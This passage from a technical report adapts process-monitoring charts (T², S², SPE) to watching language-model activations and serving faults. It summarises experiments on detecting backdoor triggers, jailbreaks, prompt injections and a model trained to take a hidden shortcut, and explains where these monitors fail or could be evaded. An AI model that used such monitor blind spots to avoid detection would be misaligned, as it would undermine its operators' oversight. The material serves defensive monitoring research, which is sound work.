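An operator following the rule can dismiss a real fault if the controllers compensate for it. Disturbance 7 is a loss of pressure in a feed line, which a controller offsets by opening a valve further. *LaplaceDiag* (2026), which learns how each valve affects the plant and looks for changes in those effects, treats this loss as a fault. Three versions of its model, each tested on 83 simulated runs, identified the affected valve in 248 of 249 evaluations. The method compares measurements with fixed averages from healthy operation, so the valve's lasting offset stays in the data. S² uses differences, which remove that offset, so if S² settles, an operator following the rule will ignore the T² chart that still shows it.

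Researchers don't agree on whether disturbances 4 and 5 are faults either. Shang, Yang and Huang would have the operator remove the alarm for disturbance 4 once the plant has settled, and Li and colleagues treat disturbance 5 as a normal change of operating condition. *MIMO and Multi-Group Comparison Problem in Process Control* (2026) uses disturbance 4 as an event that the controllers compensate for without any change in the plant's underlying dynamics. But *When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (2026) lists disturbance 4 among its candidate faults, and *Explainability for Fault Detection System in Chemical Processes* (2026) includes both 4 and 5. A method that raises no alarm after the plant settles would therefore score well or badly depending on which labeling is used.

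The disagreement is reasonable because it can't be resolved from the measurements. Cooling water may be warmer because it is summer or because a cooling tower is failing. Either way, the valve is further open and has less room to respond to the next disturbance.

A biased sensor is probably the worst case for the rule. If a pressure gauge starts to read too low, the controller raises the real pressure until the reading returns to target. In a test by Vyas and Mercangöz, such a fault began at 15 minutes and raised SPE first, because the reading no longer agreed with the other measurements. The larger T² response came only at about 47 minutes, as the false reading affected the controller. If such a plant then settles at the wrong pressure, S² will return to normal and the rule will classify the change as a new operating point under control, even though only the reading is under control and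 the real pressure could be dangerous.

### Slower movement, steady ramps and wandering set-points

S² has no alarm for a plant that moves too little. If a controller becomes sluggish or a sensor freezes, the differences shrink, and S² falls further below its limit. Zhao and Huang, in *Control Performance Monitoring with Temporal Features and Dissimilarity Analysis*, address this by comparing the differences in a recent window with those in a reference window. With $R$ features, their index is

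$$D=\frac{4}{R}\sum_{j=1}^{R}(\eta_j-0.5)^2 ,$$

where, for windows of equal length, $\eta_j$ is the recent window's share of the combined variance along direction $j$. If the two windows vary equally, every share is 0.5 and $D$ is zero. If the recent variance of a single feature is a quarter of the reference, its share is 0.2 and $D$ is 0.36. If it is four times the reference, the share is 0.8 and $D$ is again 0.36. S² would average 0.25 in the first case and 4 in the second, so only the increase could raise an alarm.

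Zhao and Huang applied the index to an experimental rig at Cranfield University that carries air, water and oil, using data with deliberate changes to the air and water set-points. They took nine steady operating conditions from one healthy run and compared the dynamics of each pair. Some pairs moved at similar speeds, but others differed clearly, especially in the slow features. This weakens the assumption behind S² that a healthy plant fluctuates in the same way wherever it operates, because S² can stay high under a legitimate new condition.

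A different extension, by Shang, Yang and Huang, handles slow ramps by adding a chart of second differences, $s_t-2s_{t-1}+s_{t-2}$, which are zero when a feature moves at constant speed. They tested it on disturbance 13, a slow drift in the reaction's chemistry that began at sample 160. S² crossed its limit before sample 200, but the chart of second differences didn't cross its own until about sample 400. They read that combination as a mild, early-stage fault, which would leave time to replace the catalyst.

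S² detected this drift because the drift gradually disrupted the controllers. S² could miss a very smooth drift. For example, if the slow feature in the table moved by 0.02 at each observation, it would add only 0.004 to S².

Many plants have no fixed operating point because operators keep changing the set-points. Zhao and Huang address this with cointegration, a technique from economics for series that wander without returning to a fixed mean. For example, two flows may each wander widely while the first stays close to twice the second. The first flow minus twice the second is then stable, and the engineer can chart it even at set-points absent from the reference. Their method tests which variables wander, finds the stable combinations among them, and applies slow feature analysis to what remains. The operator can then distinguish a change of set-point, which preserves the relation, from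 a fault that breaks it.

Other versions relax further assumptions. *Long-term dependency slow feature analysis for dynamic process monitoring* allows a feature to depend on more than its previous value. *IIoT-Enabled Health Monitoring for Integrated Heat Pump System* (2021) fits a separate model for each pattern of operation, because heat pumps often switch between patterns.

### Why unrelated requests break the rule

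Nobody appears to have published a test of S² on a language model's activations, so what follows is reasoning from how the statistic works.

Consecutive requests to a chat service usually come from people who have nothing to do with each other. There is no set-point for the activations and no controller to bring them back to one. If a bug adds the same vector $\delta$ to every activation, the difference between two affected requests is

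$$(h_t+\delta)-(h_{t-1}+\delta)=h_t-h_{t-1},$$

which is what it would have been without the bug. S² jumps once, when the bug starts, and returns to normal at the next request. In a plant, a fault that the controllers can't handle keeps the measurements moving. A language model has nothing that fights the bug, so the bug causes no further movement, however harmful it is.

A legitimate change can have the opposite effect. Consider one component with variance 1 and independent requests. Suppose Japanese requests lie at a distance of 6 from the rest along this component and grow from almost none to a third of the traffic. Compare this with a formatting bug that moves every request by 3.46:

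| Event | Average T² | Average S² | Verdict of the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy traffic | 1 | 1 | Normal |
| Formatting bug | 13 | 1 | New operating point |
| Launch in Japan | 13 | 9 | Fault |

The plant rule misjudges both changes, so an operator following it would investigate the launch and ignore the bug. S² stays high after the launch because the traffic keeps switching between Japanese and other languages, and about 41% of requests raise an S² alarm.

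Separate references for each language would remove this alternation, but the bug would still look like a new operating point.

### Differences between batches

Averaging requests over each minute makes the data more like a plant's, because the mix of users changes gradually and consecutive averages are similar. The data would then have slow features, the slowest of which would probably follow the time of day. A week of data contains only seven daily cycles, so the operator would need several weeks to estimate the slow features well.

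The launch would still raise S². In the example, the variance of a batch average also grows ninefold if requests arrive independently and the mix was constant during the reference period. In real traffic, the mix already varies from minute to minute, so the increase is smaller.

Differences between batch averages would help find abrupt changes. If a slow feature has a correlation of 0.99 from one minute to the next, a sudden step of one standard deviation adds 50 to S² but only about 1 to T². The same step spread over a day would add almost nothing to S². A jump in S² could therefore help date a software update or a large customer's arrival. An S² that stayed high could indicate a server that keeps failing and recovering, although traffic that arrives in surges would look similar.

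Cointegration may carry over to language models better than the S² rule, because it doesn't depend on a controller. The share of prompts in Japanese and the share of answers in Japanese should rise and fall together, whatever the mix of customers. If Japanese prompts triple and Japanese answers don't, the relation has broken. The operator could look for such relations between scores recorded at the end of the prompt and scores averaged over the answer. This check would miss a bug that left the relation intact, and some legitimate changes, such as a new translation product, would break the relation.

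### Differences between tokens

Each token in an answer influences later ones, because the model reads what it has already written before producing the next token. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in a token's activation. This influence is a form of feedback, but it preserves a topic or style rather than restoring a set-point.

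Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for slow and fast features directly. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that describes an activation as a sum of a few features from a large set, here 16,384. Standard ones treat each token separately, but Luo and colleagues gave each feature an EWMA of its activity over the tokens so far, with a weight learned separately for each feature. In Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B, most features were fast, while a few were very slow and carried context such as the current subject. When Luo and colleagues joined sentences from different documents, features in standard autoencoders faded faster than in natural text, so some of the persistence comes from the document's continuity.

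A token-level S² is therefore possible in principle, but a single reference for all tokens would be unreliable. Lubana and colleagues found that the correlation between tokens depends on their position in the text, and that activations occupy more dimensions as the text goes on. The operator would need separate values of $\omega$ for early and late tokens, and would have to restart the differences at each new answer. The operator would also have to exclude the very large values on the first token, or the difference between the first and second tokens would dominate the chart.

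With those precautions, S² might catch a processor that corrupts each token differently, because the activations would keep changing sharply between tokens. It would be poor at catching a model that keeps repeating one phrase, since repetition may well reduce those changes. Zhao and Huang's index would suit that case better.

Prompt injections show why a steady state in a language model is not evidence of a healthy one. Luo and colleagues found that slow features retained the signal of an injection over long contexts. If the model starts to follow a hidden instruction and continues steadily to the end of its answer, T² on those features could stay high while S² returns to normal. Under the plant rule, the attack would then count as a new operating point under control.

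## Finding the cause with evidence from outside the chart

The plant rule fails on language models because the size and speed of a shift in activations don't reveal its cause. A short proof about industrial sensors shows why a more elaborate statistic on the same data may not help either, and what kind of extra evidence would.

### Two causes that give the same readings

Suppose a gauge in a water tank starts to read 3 cm higher than before. The water may have risen, or the gauge may have slipped. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, writes each reading as

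$$y_t = q_t + b_t + n_t ,$$

where $q_t$ is the true level, $b_t$ is the gauge's bias and $n_t$ is random noise. If the water rises by $a$, the level becomes $q_t + a$. If the gauge slips by $a$, the bias becomes $b_t + a$. Either way the software receives $q_t + b_t + a + n_t$. The readings have the same distribution in both cases, so no test on them can do better than chance at telling which happened. That includes every chart described so far, if the operator computes it from this gauge alone.

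A known limit on how fast the process can move can sometimes rule out a real change. In one of Klymenko's simulations, a pump can change the water level by at most 0.075 cm per second, so a real rise of 3 cm takes at least 40 seconds. If the reading jumps by 3 cm in one second, the water level can't have risen that much, but a 3 cm climb over a minute could be either a real rise or a faulty reading.

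A slowly drifting gauge never exceeds the limit on how fast its reading can change, so catching the drift takes a second sensor that measures how fast the water is rising and doesn't share the gauge's bias. Adding up that sensor's readings gives an independent estimate of the level. Suppose the gauge drifts by 0.02 noise standard deviations per second. After 100 seconds it has drifted by 2, while the estimate from the second sensor, with an error of 0.05 per reading, is off by only about 0.5 because the errors partly cancel.

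Klymenko tested a bank of standard detectors, including CUSUM and EWMA charts, on 2,942 simulated events. The method had to attribute each event to the process, to the instrument, or to corruption of the data on its way to the software. It attributed 91.2% of detected events correctly using one channel and 99.0% with the second. The 91.2% is a poor measure of performance on the hard cases, because 39% of the events were data corruption, such as missing values and exact repeats, which is easy to spot. Of the 207 sensor drifts it detected using one channel, the method correctly attributed 2 to the instrument and wrongly attributed 176 to the process. With the second channel, it attributed 198 of 213 correctly. When Klymenko removed the speed limit, correct attribution of sudden gauge errors fell from 99.1% to zero.

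The method performed much worse on recorded data. It raised 0.22 false alarms an hour in simulation, but 3.6 an hour when Klymenko injected the same types of fault into recordings from a water-circulation rig, and correct attribution fell to 84.5%. On the rig's own labeled anomalies, it detected 32 of 33 but raised 46 false alarms an hour, about four times as many as a simple rolling threshold. That is roughly 1,100 a day, so the operator would have many alarms to sort even with a good attribution rule.

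### A harmless load change that kept SPE high

In *SPECTRA*, Sharma and Bhowmik (2026) give an example where waiting would not have helped. They simulated a four-storey building and used a nonlinear version of PCA to chart T² and SPE on features of its vibration. They also ran a "healthy twin", a physical model of the undamaged building that receives the same forces and temperatures. Their system raises an alarm only if, in consecutive time windows, the measured vibration departs from the twin's prediction and T² or SPE is above its limit.

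In the control case, the temperature varied and the pattern of forces changed after 90 seconds, but the building stayed undamaged. SPE rose above its limit and stayed there for a long time, so a rule that required only persistence would have confirmed a false alarm. The typical gap between the measurement and the twin changed by 0.1%, and this alone kept the system from raising an alarm. In another case, one storey lost 30% of its stiffness, and the gap grew more than 300-fold.

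The contrast is sharper than it would be in a real building, because Sharma and Bhowmik gave the twin the building's exact properties and the exact forces, which engineers in the field have to estimate. The operator of a language model is in a much better position than those engineers, because they have the weights and the full text of every prompt, and can run a second copy of the model on the same input.

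### Holding the input constant

An activation depends on the input $u_t$ and on the model together with its serving system, which includes the weights, the formatting code, the software and the hardware. If $f_t$ stands for all of these at time $t$, then

$$x_t = f_t(u_t).$$

On live traffic, both $u_t$ and $f_t$ can change. If new prompts and a software bug shift the recorded activations in the same way, Klymenko's argument applies to them as it does to the gauge. Real changes will rarely match exactly, but an operator who has seen neither before doesn't know which differences to look for.

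Language models have a loose equivalent of the pump's speed limit. Unrelated customers rarely all change what they ask in the same second, so a shift that affects every customer at once probably comes from the system. This reasoning doesn't apply to a single customer, who can start a new automated job at any moment.

Fixed prompts are more dependable. The operator sends the same inputs through the live service at intervals, so $u_t$ stays constant and any change in their activations must come from $f_t$. In some models, every input begins with the same special token, which serves as a fixed prompt one token long.

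For fixed prompts, T² needs a different reference. The operator compares each prompt with its own average over healthy runs, $\bar{x}_j$ for prompt $j$, and estimates the covariance $S_{\text{run}}$ from the differences between repeated runs of the same prompt:

$$T^2 = (x_{j,t}-\bar{x}_j)^{\top} S_{\text{run}}^{-1} (x_{j,t}-\bar{x}_j).$$

The chart is far more sensitive on repeated runs of a fixed prompt than on live traffic. Suppose a score has a standard deviation of 1 across live requests but only 0.01 across repeated runs of one prompt. A bug that moves the score by 0.1 adds 0.01 to T² on live traffic and 100 on the fixed prompt.

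Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, ran a version of this on commercial services, using the probabilities of the first output token instead of activations. In trials on open models, their method could detect a single step of further training. They then sent the prompt "x" every hour to 189 model endpoints for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They couldn't tell whether the model or the hardware had changed, and none of the providers they contacted confirmed a change. A service's operator can check both directly.

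### Comparing alarms on live traffic and fixed prompts

Running both charts gives four combinations. The examples are again invented.

| Live traffic | Fixed prompts | Likely source | Possible fault | Possible legitimate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Quiet | The inputs | A customer's program sends every conversation twice. | The company launches in Japan. |
| Alarm | Alarm | The system, perhaps with the inputs | An update wraps every prompt in the wrong formatting. | The operator installs a planned new model. |
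| Quiet | Alarm | The system, by less than traffic normally varies | A server loads the weights at too low a precision. | The operator moves to a newer type of processor. |
| Quiet | Quiet | No detectable change | A processor fails only on rare inputs. | A few new customers arrive. |

When live traffic raises an alarm but the fixed prompts don't, the operator should start by reading a sample of the unusual requests and checking which customers sent them. This pattern suggests a change in use, but it doesn't rule out a system fault that the fixed prompts fail to trigger. If the Japanese launch applies the wrong formatting only to Japanese prompts, English fixed prompts won't raise an alarm, and the operator may accept the bug as part of the new regime.

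The fixed prompts should take the same route through the service as customers' messages. The faulty update then wraps them in the wrong formatting too, and both charts alarm. If a test program inserts them after the formatting step, only the live-traffic chart alarms, and the bug looks like a change in use.

When both charts alarm, the system has changed, but the inputs may have changed too. To find out, operators can fix or reverse the system change and see whether the live alarm continues. This is safer than subtracting the shift seen on fixed prompts from the live activations, which would isolate the effect of changed inputs only if the system change shifted the activations equally for every input. That is unlikely for most bugs.

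If only the fixed prompts trigger an alarm, the recording software may be the cause. Khatri describes a release test that compares activations recorded from two serving programs and requires them to agree within a relative error of 0.001. The test guards against recording the output of one part of a layer instead of the running total, which makes the relative error about 1. The model would still answer normally after such a mistake, but the chart would alarm. If the mistake affected recordings of all traffic, the live chart would probably alarm too.

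### Numerical noise between runs

Identical prompts don't always give identical activations. Computers round each sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the total slightly, and the order often depends on how many requests the server processes together (the batch size). *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that, in a common 16-bit format, the probability of the most likely token varied with a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points when the batch size or processor type changed.

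The healthy runs used to estimate $S_{\text{run}}$ should therefore cover busy and quiet hours and every type of processor in service. If they all come from a quiet Sunday night, the chart may alarm on Monday morning because the servers are busier.

The noise also grows quickly once the model starts generating text, because one different token changes the input to every later step and the operator is no longer comparing the same text. Reading the activations at the last prompt token avoids this. To cover generation as well, the operator can feed the model a stored answer token by token, as *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) does when comparing hardware and batch sizes.

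Some serving systems remove the noise. *Vosti* (2026) describes one designed to give bitwise-identical output scores for the same prompt, settings and deployment, although it is slower than the default modes of two widely used systems. With no variation between runs, $S_{\text{run}}$ is zero and T² is undefined, but the operator doesn't need it because any difference means that something changed.

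Where noise remains, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ekka*, offer a comparison that needs no covariance matrix. They run the same prompt through the serving program and through a trusted reference program, and compute

$$R=\frac{\lVert X_T-Y_R\rVert}{\lVert X_R-Y_R\rVert+\epsilon}.$$

Here $X_T$ is the activation from the serving program, $X_R$ is the reference program's activation at the same low precision, $Y_R$ is its activation at full precision, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. If rounding alone moves the reference by 0.02 and the serving program differs by 0.021, the ratio is about 1. If a bug raises that difference to 0.2, the ratio is about 10. In their tests, 99% of correct components had ratios below about 1.4, while faulty components had ratios from 3.1 to over 1,000.

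Gu and colleagues then look for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high, which points to the code that contains the bug. On 17 real bugs, a single run ranked the right component in its top three 80% of the time. They caution that the method works less well for hardware corruption and timing bugs, because those don't produce a stable difference to trace.

### Faults on some servers or some inputs

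Fixed prompts can reveal a fault only on the servers they reach. If two of 100 servers are faulty and the operator sends one round of prompts an hour to a random server, it takes 50 hours on average to reach a faulty one. Sending five prompts an hour to every server takes 500 requests an hour, about 8% of the traffic in the earlier example of 100 requests a minute. It also lets the operator compare servers at the same moment. If one server differs from otherwise identical ones, its hardware is a likely cause, whereas a change on all of them suggests a problem in shared software.

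An hourly check of every server has a one-in-six chance of coinciding with a ten-minute fault, so it makes sense to run an extra check as soon as the chart signals an alarm on live traffic.

Other faults depend on the input. *Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (2021) describes a machine in which one processor core wrongly returned zero for some exponentiations and computed others correctly. The machine's system logs contained no errors. Meta (2025) reports that such silent errors now affect about one device in a thousand and can also depend on temperature, voltage and age.

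If one prompt in 100 triggers a fault, a set of 20 prompts has an 82% chance of missing it, and sending the same 20 every hour doesn't lower that chance. A set of 300 would have a 5% chance of missing it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) reports better detection from combining several prompts. Some triggers will still be too rare for any set of practical size to catch.

For those, the operator can replay the requests that raised the alarm. If the service saved both the prompt and its activation, a trusted copy of the model can process the prompt again:

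- If the new activation matches the saved one within numerical noise, the live system processed that text as the trusted copy would, so the text is the likely reason for the alarm.
- If they differ, something went wrong in the live system or in the recording.

Replay works even after a short fault has ended, because the saved activation still contains the error. It also takes relatively little compute, because a model can process a finished exchange in parallel. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts this at three to five times the speed of generating the exchange. Its method detected a model compressed to 4 bits from the activations of only two output tokens, while comparing the generated text took up to 300 tokens.

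A match doesn't rule out every fault in the model, because if both copies contain the same backdoor, they will respond to the trigger in the same way. Replaying text that has already been formatted will also reproduce any formatting bug, so the operator should start from the user's original message and use the earlier version of the formatting code. Replay requires storing users' messages, which privacy rules or customer contracts may forbid.

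### Deployment logs and past faults

Operators can often find a likely cause straight away in a log of software releases, configuration changes and new customers, but coincidences are common. If an operator makes ten changes a day at random times, there is a 19% chance that at least one falls within any given half hour. The CUSUM helps by estimating when the departure began. If that estimate narrows the window to five minutes, the chance of a coincidence falls to about 3%.

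The operator can get stronger evidence by undoing the suspected change. If the activations on the fixed prompts return to their old values after a rollback and shift again when the operator reinstalls the update, the update is almost certainly the cause. Developers already diagnose bugs this way. In a study of 70 resolved bugs in two serving programs, Gu and colleagues found that switching settings on and off was one of the two most common diagnostic steps. An empty log is only weak evidence that nothing is wrong, since the machine with the faulty core also had clean logs.

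The operator can also use the scores to compare a departure's direction with those of past faults. If $t_a$ are the average scores of the affected requests and $s_a$ are the scores saved from an earlier fault, their similarity is

$$\frac{\sum_a t_a s_a/\lambda_a}{\sqrt{\sum_a t_a^2/\lambda_a}\ \sqrt{\sum_a s_a^2/\lambda_a}} .$$

The similarity between a departure and a past fault is the cosine of the angle between them after scaling each component by its standard deviation. On the earlier chart with variances 4 and 1, a departure at (8, 0) has a similarity of 0.95 with a past fault at (6, 1) and zero with one at (0, 4). A random direction would reach a similarity of 0.9 about one time in seven with two components, but almost never with 50.

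A close match still doesn't prove that the cause is the same, because a legitimate change can move activations in the same direction. Signatures are most useful when no legitimate use could produce them. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, injected faults into matrix calculations and saw brief spikes, lasting changes to the weights, and "not a number" values, which mark undefined results. The lasting changes occurred because training keeps updating the weights. A deployed model's weights don't change, so the effects of a brief arithmetic fault should usually end with the requests it affected.

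A "not a number" value in an activation is clear evidence of a fault, but a T² chart can miss it. The value makes T² undefined, and in most programming languages checking whether an undefined value exceeds the control limit returns false, so the chart raises no alarm. The software needs a separate check for such values. It should also check for identical activations at the end of different prompts, which could mean that the recorder is stuck or that the server is reusing another request's stored results.

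*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated hardware faults in a data-centre processor and catalogued the patterns of wrong bits they produced. These patterns could help operators create signatures for faults they haven't yet seen. Records of past faults need consistent labels, and *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) recommends a simple set of incident categories and regular reviews of how staff apply them. Signatures are also no longer valid once the operator installs a new version of the model.

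### Checking whether answers got worse

Finding the source of a change leaves open whether it did any harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, test that directly, using labels that show whether each answer was right. The operator chooses a measure of error and a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The test then raises an alarm when

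$$L_t > U + \varepsilon ,$$

where $U$ is an upper confidence bound on the error rate in healthy data and $L_t$ is a lower bound on the error rate since monitoring began. The bounds allow for continuous checking, so the probability of ever raising a false alarm stays below a level set in advance.

Podkopaev and Ramdas distorted images of handwritten digits and counted a distortion as harmful if it raised a network's error rate by more than 10 percentage points. Of the distortions they tried, only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, even though it looked the mildest to a person. How large a change looks is therefore an unreliable guide to how much harm it does, and the same may well be true of distances between activations.

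For a language model, the labels might come from human reviewers or from whether generated code passes its tests. Labels often arrive late, and the statistical test can need many of them. Suppose the upper bound on healthy error is 7%, the tolerance is 5 points and the true error rate has risen to 15%. A single check at 95% confidence would need about 380 labels, and continuous checking would need more. The labels should come from a random sample of requests, since users are more likely to report bad answers than good ones.

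The test also detects lasting harm better than short faults. If 10,000 answers with a 5% error rate precede 200 with a 50% error rate, the average over the whole period rises only to 5.9%. Podkopaev and Ramdas describe a remedy that starts a new test at every observation and raises an alarm when any of the tests does. This method will eventually raise false alarms, though on average no more often than once in a chosen number of observations.

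Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, need no correct answers, only a program that scores some aspect of behaviour, such as toxicity, from 0 to 1. The original and current models answer the same prompts, and a small neural network $\phi$ learns from earlier batches how their scores differ. The test starts with a wealth of 1 and multiplies it after each prompt by

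$$\frac{1+\phi(b)-\phi(b')}{e^{\varepsilon}} ,$$

where $b$ and $b'$ are the two models' scores. It declares a change when the wealth reaches 20, which keeps the chance of a false alarm below 5%. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ makes wealth grow more slowly. If $\phi(b)-\phi(b')$ were always 0.1, the test would need 33 prompts at a tolerance of 0.0038 and 156 at a tolerance of 0.076.

Those two tolerances come from the toxicity experiment. The smaller is the distance between Llama 3 and the same model with different sampling settings, and the larger is the distance between Llama 3 and a version trained to refuse less. With the smaller tolerance, the test detected all five versions that Richter and colleagues had trained on unrelated tasks. They warn that the test isn't designed to detect isolated changes such as backdoors, which may never appear on ordinary prompts.

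The tolerance sets how large a change the test allows, regardless of whether the change is an improvement. In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues replaced Llama 3 with a model that translated much better, and the test signalled a change within 100 prompts in nearly every run. An operator who wants alarms only for deterioration needs a measure that distinguishes better from worse, such as the error rate used by Podkopaev and Ramdas. However, their test runs on live traffic, so it can also raise an alarm when the model is unchanged but new customers ask harder questions.

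### What only the operator can decide

Karvonen and colleagues faced the question of which differences are acceptable when they tried to define numerical noise. They set their limits by pooling results from several configurations they considered correct. For one model, a widely used program running the same weights produced about as large a difference from the rest as deliberately compressing the model's working memory did. They left that program out of the main pool because it would have hidden smaller faults, and concluded that users must decide whether such a difference is acceptable.

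The same evidence from the fixed prompts, the deployment log and the labels can therefore lead to different decisions. Suppose an operator compresses a model to cut costs, and the error rate rises from 5% to 6%. That may be a reasonable trade for a free service, but a hospital that pays for the uncompressed model could treat the change as a fault.

Changes in use pose the same problem even when every answer is correct. If students discover that a shop's support assistant will do their homework, T² will raise alarms on live traffic but not on the fixed prompts, and the error rate may not rise. Some shops would block the students and others would welcome the publicity, so whether this is a legitimate new operating regime depends on what the shop wants.

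Operators make these decisions whenever they choose an error measure, a tolerance or a list of permitted uses. It is better to write them down before an alarm, along with who can approve an exception, because accepting a change that has lasted for weeks is usually easier than reversing it.

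## What experiments on language models have shown

An operator who has decided what to accept still needs to know how often the chart will raise an alarm for something acceptable. The closest evidence comes from experiments with detectors that measure how far a language model's activations are from a set of normal ones. Most of these experiments score single prompts or answers rather than a stream of traffic, so they can show whether distance identifies a bad input, but not whether a monitor can tell a short departure from a lasting one.

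Many of these experiments report an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad input scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms at the operator's alarm limit.

### Distances from 200 clean prompts

Min and colleagues tested their layer-by-layer distance on backdoors, jailbreaks and prompt injections. Their detector scores each prompt before the model answers and blocks it if the combined distance exceeds a limit meant to flag 10% of clean prompts. On average, it missed 0.9% of backdoor triggers in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.7% in Gemma-2 and 1.3% in Qwen2.5-14B. The last average excludes one version of Qwen2.5-14B whose backdoor behavior also appeared on clean prompts.

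The percentages of other prompts that it flagged were:

| Prompt | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean instructions | 13 | 16.5 | 17 | 22 |
| Jailbreak that gives the model an unrestricted persona | 92 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak framed as a creative exercise | 62 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| Jailbreak with a gibberish ending | 65.5 | 84.5 | 99 | 99 |
| Harmful request with no jailbreak | 27 | 65 | 61 | 92 |
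| Email with an injected instruction | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Code question with injected malicious code | 43 | 88 | 91 | 100 |

For the last two rows, the reference sets came from emails and code questions, and the false positive rates were between 13% and 19%.

The average false positive rate in every group of tests was above the 10% target, ranging from about 12% to 22%. Min and colleagues attribute the excess to chance variation in a reference of only 200 examples. But chance should have put the rate below 10% about as often as above it, and only 2 of the 56 backdoor tests came out below. All eight email and code tests, which used different data, were also above the target. A more likely cause is that the reference examples helped set the means and standard deviations that the detector used to score them. This makes their distances slightly too small, which is also why reference data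 need a lower T² limit than new observations.

A false positive rate of 15% would make the detector hard to use on busy traffic. At 100 requests a minute, it would block about 15 harmless ones. If one request in 1,000 were an attack and the detector caught them all, it would still block about 150 harmless requests for each attack. Reducing the rate to the 0.5% used in earlier examples would require a much higher limit, and the detector would then miss more attacks than the table shows.

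### Harmful requests, wrong answers and injected code

On Llama-3, the detector flagged 27% of plainly harmful requests and 13% of clean ones, with an AUROC of only 0.647. LLMScan, a detector that learns from labeled attacks, reached 0.986 on the same requests. The model therefore did process harmful requests differently, but the distance gave little weight to the differences that set them apart from clean ones. LLMScan also runs the model 65 to 113 times per prompt, so labels may not account for the whole gap between the detectors.

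The prompt injection results show more clearly that the detector responded to how out of place the text was, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it was. The detector flagged every injected instruction in the emails, although these were harmless changes of task, such as a request to answer in a cipher. It missed more than half of the malicious code that Min and colleagues inserted into code questions for Llama-3, where additional code looks normal. In one case, adding malicious code to a question about a Python error lowered its distance from 4.24 to 3.65, so the attack looked more normal than the clean question.

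Min and colleagues also tested whether the distance could predict wrong answers, using 817 questions built around common misconceptions. The AUROC was between 0.475 and 0.580 on three models, close to guessing. They expected this, because the prompt isn't unusual when a model has a fact wrong. An operator therefore can't treat a lack of alarms at the last prompt token as evidence that the answers are right. An attacker who knows how the monitor works can also make some attacks much harder to detect.

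### Alice and Bob

The fault may also be a change in how the model reaches its answers. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) built such a fault into Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. They trained the models to answer correctly when a prompt mentions one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use an unreliable shortcut when it mentions one of 16 others, such as Bob. The detector had to flag when the model was using the shortcut.

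The reference contained only easy questions with four of the Alice names, while the test contained difficult questions with the other twelve names of each kind. Even the normal test prompts therefore differed from the reference in two harmless ways, as prompts in a legitimate new operating regime would.

The Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. Results varied much more between tasks than between the two models. On Llama, the average AUROC across all the detectors Johnston and colleagues tried was between 0.89 and 0.97 for five kinds of arithmetic, but 0.49 for questions about city populations and 0.53 for judging sentiment. Detectors generally did worse on tasks where the model had learned a weaker difference between Alice and Bob. Sentiment was an exception, because the model's behaviour differed clearly between the two but the Mahalanobis distance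 still failed to detect the difference.

The choice of names in the prompts strongly affected detection. EleutherAI, the research group behind this work, first used a version in which every normal prompt said Alice and every faulty one said Bob. A simple detector averaged 0.95 on it, but could have succeeded just by detecting an unfamiliar name. When Johnston and colleagues added more names but kept the same Mahalanobis detector and Mistral model, detection stayed the same or got worse on every task except modular addition, and got much worse on several. Some of the original success therefore probably came from detecting a new word in the prompt.

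Two of the tasks also contained a large, unplanned harmless change. In the science questions, the answer was "true" for more than 99% of the easy questions and "false" for more than 99% of the hard ones. Detectors on Mistral averaged 0.524 there, barely better than guessing. The population questions had an equally extreme reversal, but detectors on Mistral averaged 0.909. So a large harmless change can hide a fault, but it doesn't always.

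EleutherAI's earlier tests on Mistral included a Mahalanobis distance along only the top principal components, which is very close to T². Its AUROC averaged 0.796, compared with 0.871 for the distance in all directions. On questions about which hemisphere a city is in, restricting the distance to those components lowered the AUROC from 0.988 to 0.754. This may be because components fitted to Alice's answers need not include the direction in which Bob's differ. An SPE chart might have detected what T² missed, but EleutherAI didn't test one. The same restriction raised the AUROC from 0.568 to 0.673 on a task about whether one sentence follows from another.

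The plots of the population questions show why the individual scores are worth keeping. At layer 16, the first principal component separated Alice's answers from Bob's. The second separated the easy reference questions from the hard but normal ones, perhaps because it tracked the size of the city. A person looking at the plot could tell the fault from the harmless change, but T² would combine the two scores into one number and lose that distinction.

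These AUROCs also don't show how many harmless prompts would raise an alarm. Suppose T² averages 10 on easy questions and 40 on hard ones when the model works normally, and 80 on hard ones when it uses the shortcut, with little overlap between the three groups. The AUROC on the hard questions would be close to 1. But an operator who set the alarm limit at 25, based on the easy questions, would get an alarm on nearly every hard question, whether or not the model used the shortcut.

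### Batches and streams

A batch of new traffic contains information that a single prompt lacks, because it shows the direction in which many prompts have moved. Johnston and colleagues' best detector, which they call quantum entropy, uses the whole unlabeled test set in three steps:

1. It rescales the new activations so that the reference would have a variance of 1 in every direction.
2. It finds the direction in which the rescaled new activations vary most.
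3. It gives extra weight to each prompt's distance along that direction.

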